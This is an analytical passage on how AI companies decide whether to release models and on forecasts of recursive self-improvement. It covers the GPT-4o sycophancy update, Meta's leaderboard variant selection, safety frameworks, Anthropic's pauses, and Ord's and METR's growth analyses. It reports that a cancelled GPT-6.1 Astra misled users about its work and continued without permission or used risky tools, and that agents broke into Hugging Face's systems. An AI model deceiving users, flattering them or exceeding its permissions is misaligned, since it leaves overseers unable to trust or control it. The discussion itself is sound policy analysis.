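OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

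The measures behind this decision were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn better ones. The model was therefore likely to do well in the test whether or not it had become more useful. Adding more users wouldn't have removed this bias, since people may like an agreeable answer when they get it and be harmed by it later.

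OpenAI's testers were the only part of the review that detected anything wrong, and their complaint, though vague, was a good reason to look for a specific fault before releasing the update to everyone. But a company that let any unease block a launch might reject many good models, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

OpenAI then changed its release criteria. The evaluations that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. It committed to treating false statements, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests with users had gone well. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for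 volunteers in some cases.

### Selecting a model to win votes

Meta had run into a similar problem with user approval earlier that month. On LMArena, a public leaderboard, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised the score of an experimental version of the Maverick model that it had optimised for conversation. That version ranked second, but the version that developers could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the two versions were different.

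*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before launching Llama 4. The leaderboard's rules let companies do this and publish only the scores they chose.

Picking the best of 27 scores also selects for luck. If the variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 10 points, the winner gains about 20 points by luck, equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equal model. New votes after launch would gradually remove this advantage.

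They wouldn't remove the advantage of a model that is better at winning votes but no better at the work people need. The fall from second to 32nd is probably too large to be luck alone, so most of it presumably came from the optimisation for conversation.

### Requirements that capability can't offset

Safety frameworks are companies' published policies on what they must do before they train, use or release a dangerous model. They work like the hard thresholds described earlier, so a candidate that fails a safety requirement can't make up for it with a better coding score.

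The requirements also become stricter as models become more capable. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it can be released. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A more capable successor can therefore fail to meet the requirements with the same safeguards that were sufficient for its predecessor.

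OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would. The Critical level covers fully automated AI research, or a sustained period in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A self-improvement loop that speeds up enough would therefore have to meet stricter conditions to continue.

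People still have to judge whether test results amount to High capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A higher benchmark score can't lower OpenAI's requirements, but the 2025 framework allows the company to adjust them, subject to several conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Outside checks could limit this discretion, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they have much force yet. He values the companies' risk reports, which often contain embarrassing findings, but thinks a company could game its report if it wanted to. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they are good enough.

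OpenAI applied a strict standard in September 2026, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the candidate wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and was less likely to give up early. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes continued without permission or used outside tools when doing so could be risky. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

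Each model was better than the other in some ways, so OpenAI had to decide which differences mattered. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. These aims conflict because an agent that won't give up may also keep going when it reaches a restriction. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar".

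In early 2025, a test for deception would mostly have served to track progress, but by September 2026 dishonest reporting could stop a launch. This change fits the commitment OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, though the company was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into the systems of the AI development platform Hugging Face that summer, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents.

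The rejected model may still have successors, because OpenAI hoped to reuse its base model in later versions of GPT-6. Reusing it seems reasonable if the faults came from training after the base model was built, but OpenAI was still investigating their cause. Like an archive, this reuse keeps the useful parts of a rejected candidate, but it could also pass on the faults.

### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

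A company can hold back a model at several points besides its release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described restrictions at four of them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some news reports treated the first two as one, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them.

| What Anthropic restricted | How long the restriction lasts |
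|---|---|
| Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its systems for detecting misuse improve |
| Employees' use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training because it wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson,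 2026) reports that he said the misuse detectors were not yet good enough for more capable models.

The last two restrictions matter most for recursive self-improvement. A model can write code and run experiments for its successor without a public release, so pausing general release doesn't by itself interrupt the loop. The 14-day wait interrupts it only briefly and doesn't apply to safety research.

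Several critics think the effect will be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Under the same forecasting model, a 14-day wait before every new model joined capabilities research would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He therefore considers this wait the more important measure and would make it longer.

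Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car.

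These estimates are a fair reason to doubt that the measures will gain much time. They are less useful for judging the training delay's main purpose, which is to make the next model safer and harder to steal. Six weeks could be useful for that purpose even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The delay runs until January, so nobody can yet know whether it has made the model safer or harder to steal.

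Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects instead that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original start date and only it will decide when the work is good enough. In its October share prospectus, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it later presented as a safety measure. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

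Anthropic sets the requirement and decides whether it has met it. OpenAI did the same when it released the GPT-4o update and when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei proposes letting the government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Lifland supports this but expects the decisions to remain disputed, because the science of risk assessment isn't yet good enough to settle them.

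## Forecasts that treat AI capability as one number

AI companies look at dozens of test results before they replace a model. But forecasts of where repeated replacement will lead usually model a single quantity, the capability A of the best AI system, and how A affects its own growth.

### The standard growth model

Many of these forecasts start from one equation, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines in detail:

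dA/dt = kAʳ

The left side is how fast capability grows, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further growth. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r below 1, the doublings get slower. With r = 1, they all take the same time, which is exponential growth. With r above 1, they shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and A goes to infinity on a particular date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

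Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year:

| r | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.59 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | Infinite |

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something outside the model, such as the limits of the hardware, must limit growth before the date the equation gives. The equation could still fit well until that happens.

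Growth can also be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date. A forecaster using the standard equation would still conclude from the first three months that r is above 1. A singularity depends on how A grows at every future level, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm one or rule it out without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

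### Efficiency in place of intelligence

Nobody has an agreed unit of intelligence. Several recent models avoid the problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power supplies. Ord shows how this leads to the standard equation. It begins with a model of technical progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

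Here L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and β is positive because the easy ideas go first. If AI systems do all the research, the labour supply is computing power C times efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so a singularity requires λ to exceed β. If doubling the number of researchers raises their output by about half, λ is roughly 0.6. Then r is 1.2 if β is 0.4, but only 0.8 if β is 0.8.

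Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, because the supply of artificial researchers grows without any of them becoming smarter. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes it smarter, but an actual intelligence explosion remains unmodelled.

Efficiency is a good quantity for a self-improvement loop to measure, because improving it means doing the same work with fewer resources. Autoresearch did this when it cut the time needed to match GPT-2. But these forecasting models assume that AI can do every part of a researcher's job, which is much of what critics of a single number dispute.

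The sizes of λ and β are also uncertain. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Ramez Naam estimated in October 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. Ord warns that if the true values are near the border, measurements of capability are too rough to show which side of it the values are on.

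### How the scale changes the curve

Two people can agree on which AI system is more capable and still disagree about how fast capability is growing. If A grows exponentially, log A grows in a straight line:

A = A₀eᵏᵗ, so log A = log A₀ + kt.

Ord uses chess as an example. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one will beat the other. Papers often describe chess programs as improving linearly, which is roughly true of their Elo ratings, but their strength on the underlying measure has grown exponentially.

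A singularity remains after this change. In the bottom row of the table, log A is about 0.7 after one year, 1.4 after a year and a half and 3.0 after 1.9 years. It rises more slowly than A but still goes to infinity at two years, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

A singularity in a capability forecast disappears when the forecast measures capability on a scale with a ceiling. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, then 99%, then all of them. The average number of tasks per mistake goes from 10 to 100 to infinity, which is a singularity, but accuracy only rises to 100%.

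Ord thinks this applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the benchmark, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

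Computational efficiency could have a similar limitation. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and even unlimited computing power might not help current methods much on problems without such a check.

### The time each round takes

A single number for capability also leaves out how long each round of improvement lasts, which Ord calls the generation time. The standard equation treats growth as continuous, but designing and training a successor takes time, and its abilities can't help with the next one until it exists. Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, a singularity needs exactly two things:

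- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total.

If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, and adding just 1 to A each round is enough for a singularity. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so there is no singularity even if A grows a millionfold each round.

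Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. An AI system can redesign its own harness in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of the process and would probably run out of improvements on their own. If each AI generation still multiplied A by the same factor, growth would speed up until generation times reached that minimum, continue as a much faster exponential, and eventually level off.

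None of this makes the process safe, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year. But it does suggest that companies should report generation times, as Ord proposes, as well as capability scores. A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days sets a minimum length for rounds that depend on a new frontier model, though changes to harnesses can continue in the meantime.

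### The case for a general index

The main empirical argument for using one number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) applied factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores with a few underlying quantities, to two public leaderboards. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation between models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted better than one. Both studies are old for this field.

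The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the benchmarks they share connect them. When models reach full marks on an old benchmark, a harder one can take over.

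Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, two years of such progress would look like this:

| Measure | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 150 | 164 | 178 |
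| Benchmark score | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Odds of success | 1 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 16.4 to 1 |

Progress is steady when measured by the index, slowing when measured by the benchmark, and exponential when measured by the odds, so a forecast of linear or exponential AI progress needs to specify the scale.

Some differences between abilities are small compared with this overall rise. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude's general index with versions of it built only from software or mathematics benchmarks. Claude models have mostly scored above their general level in software and below it in mathematics. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics was within one point, less than a month of progress at the current rate.

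This is good evidence that one number can describe how existing models compare, but weaker evidence that one number can guide a self-improvement loop. Newer models are often trained with more computing power and better data, which improve many abilities together, whereas a loop can change one thing at a time. When the agent in *RSI-Env* tried to improve its knowledge, it gained on factual questions but lost far more on science questions. A correlation across models that companies built in broadly similar ways may not hold for changes that a loop selects because they raise a score.

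### A measure of pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark tasks. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is its average error when it predicts text it hasn't seen:

log-perplexity = average of −log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

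Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models scoring below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on this number and others, until their methods of monitoring AI improve.

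The measure is useful for tracking one stage of development, but it would have been a poor guide to overall progress. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare unless the companies use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it used OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer.

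Log-perplexity also can't fall below a level set by how unpredictable the text is. It would therefore never show a singularity, even if some other measure of ability were approaching one.

### Uneven abilities and bottlenecks

An average score can rise without improving the work that matters. Suppose an AI system's research output equals the lower of its scores on two skills, coding and choosing experiments, and it scores 10 on both. Raising its coding score to 20 lifts the average from 10 to 15, but its research output stays at 10.

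AI systems' research abilities are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. The average is 46%, but an agent working on a project that needed one task of each kind would complete all three only about 7% of the time if the successes were independent.

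According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Anthropic similarly finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals.

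A bottleneck can greatly limit how much faster coding speeds up research overall. In July 2026, METR examined what could be inferred from Anthropic's researchers producing eight times as much code (METR, 2026). If coding and other research tasks strongly depend on each other, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, yet the researchers would be only about 2.75 times as productive overall. If the two kinds of work can easily replace each other, researchers would have shifted more of their time into coding, and a 4.2-fold rise in code per hour would explain the same output. Both cases fit the eightfold increase, so the amount of code can't be used to tell which is right.

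*My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar estimate for a whole company. It puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times but the speed-up in AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on other research work, computing power for experiments, larger training runs and data.

Bottlenecks can also make progress more sudden. In the example with two skills, if coding has already reached 20 and the system's choice of experiments then improves from 10 to 20, the average rises by a third, from 15 to 20, but output doubles. A forecaster watching the average would overestimate progress while only coding improves, then underestimate it when the choice of experiments catches up.

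Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on the ECI and METR's time horizon are already too high. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than such forecasts implied. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so it makes sense that they show better results than field data. But OpenAI cautions, according to iXBT, that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If employees now hand over messier work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

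### An explosion without general intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers a way to keep Good's argument without assuming that intelligence is one thing. His argument needs two claims:

1. Some capacity G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. Other capacities that people care about tend to rise with G.

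If a system can build a successor with 10% more G, and each successor can do the same, G is about 2.6 times as high after ten rounds. Any capacity that tracks G rises too, though perhaps more slowly. This calculation doesn't require combining mathematics, persuasion and engineering into a total.

Chalmers recognises that either claim could fail. Returns might diminish, so the tenth successor improves on the ninth by only 1%. Or the correlation might break down, so programming ability amplifies itself without much improvement in solving social or scientific problems.

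In Chalmers's argument, the difficulty becomes finding G. A coding score is the obvious candidate, but an agent's own score only weakly predicted its descendants' performance in the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, skill at improving agents carried over to a new domain. That is closer to what his argument requires, but the experiments didn't show that the skill amplifies itself.

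The second claim also limits what follows from the first. If some ability tracks G only up to a ceiling, G could explode while that ability stops improving. Ord's point about fields without checkable answers is a specific case of this. Chalmers's argument therefore supports forecasting with one number if that number measures the ability to build better systems, but it gives no reason to expect an average of benchmarks to measure that ability.

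### Lambert's argument from friction

In 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that agents are good at optimising a single metric, while research on leading models requires balancing many. A change that improves a model's mathematics may make the model slower or less pleasant to talk to, and someone has to decide whether to keep the change.

*Lossy self-improvement*, published by Interconnects AI, lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep producing better models. It must amplify itself, with each model yielding bigger improvements than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency. The article predicts that friction will break these conditions, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more loss and repetition. Progress would then be substantial and socially disruptive but "more linear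 than exponential".

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also says that a common error in AI forecasts is to treat AI research as mere hill-climbing, meaning a search for ever higher scores on a fixed measure.

The evidence supports part of Lambert's argument. Even on PostTrainBench, where agents had only one score to raise at a time, the models they trained scored far below the developers' own models on average. Agents at OpenAI still do little of the planning. iXBT reports that researchers there attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mainly to people, although some pretraining specialists had developed ideas jointly with an agent.

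But current systems can handle several measures. Harmony Harness improved functionality and security together, and MOAE improved task success and safety. Those systems worked with two or three measures that people had chosen, which is easier than noticing that an important measure is missing. Lambert's claim is more convincing about that kind of judgement than about optimisation.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI

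The strongest evidence against a forecast of steady progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's researchers had access to internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed about 15 staff members.

They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement behind this estimate is quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

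According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers this number very uncertain. Most of the contribution comes from AI that assists people, not from fully autonomous research.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Adding newer unreleased models raised Anthropic's figure from 1.7 to 1.9. One of these, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

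METR warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. It adds that the estimate could be too low for future years if automating more kinds of research speeds progress up further. METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

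Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

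These results count against Lambert's expectation of a roughly straight line, at least on the index, but they fit his idea of friction. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet the company's progress only doubled. METR treats these self-reports as very weak evidence, so the gap doesn't measure how much is lost to friction, but large individual gains evidently don't translate fully into faster progress.

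A doubled rate doesn't by itself establish recursive gain, because Sunehag measures that gain relative to the resources used, and companies now use far more AI labour than they did a year ago. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. The acceleration is more significant under the efficiency models, which count a growing supply of AI labour as part of the feedback loop.

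OpenAI's version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports. This is about 17% faster than Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, but the two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration and can't be compared with Anthropic's 1.9. OpenAI attributes the steep recent improvement in its log-perplexity mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

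OpenAI bases its safety decisions on levels of self-improvement capability instead of relying on the index. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that Astra reaches the High level and Sol does not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released externally. The two models scored within half a point of each other on the coding benchmark mentioned earlier, so a forecast based on that score alone would have rated them almost equally able to improve their successors.
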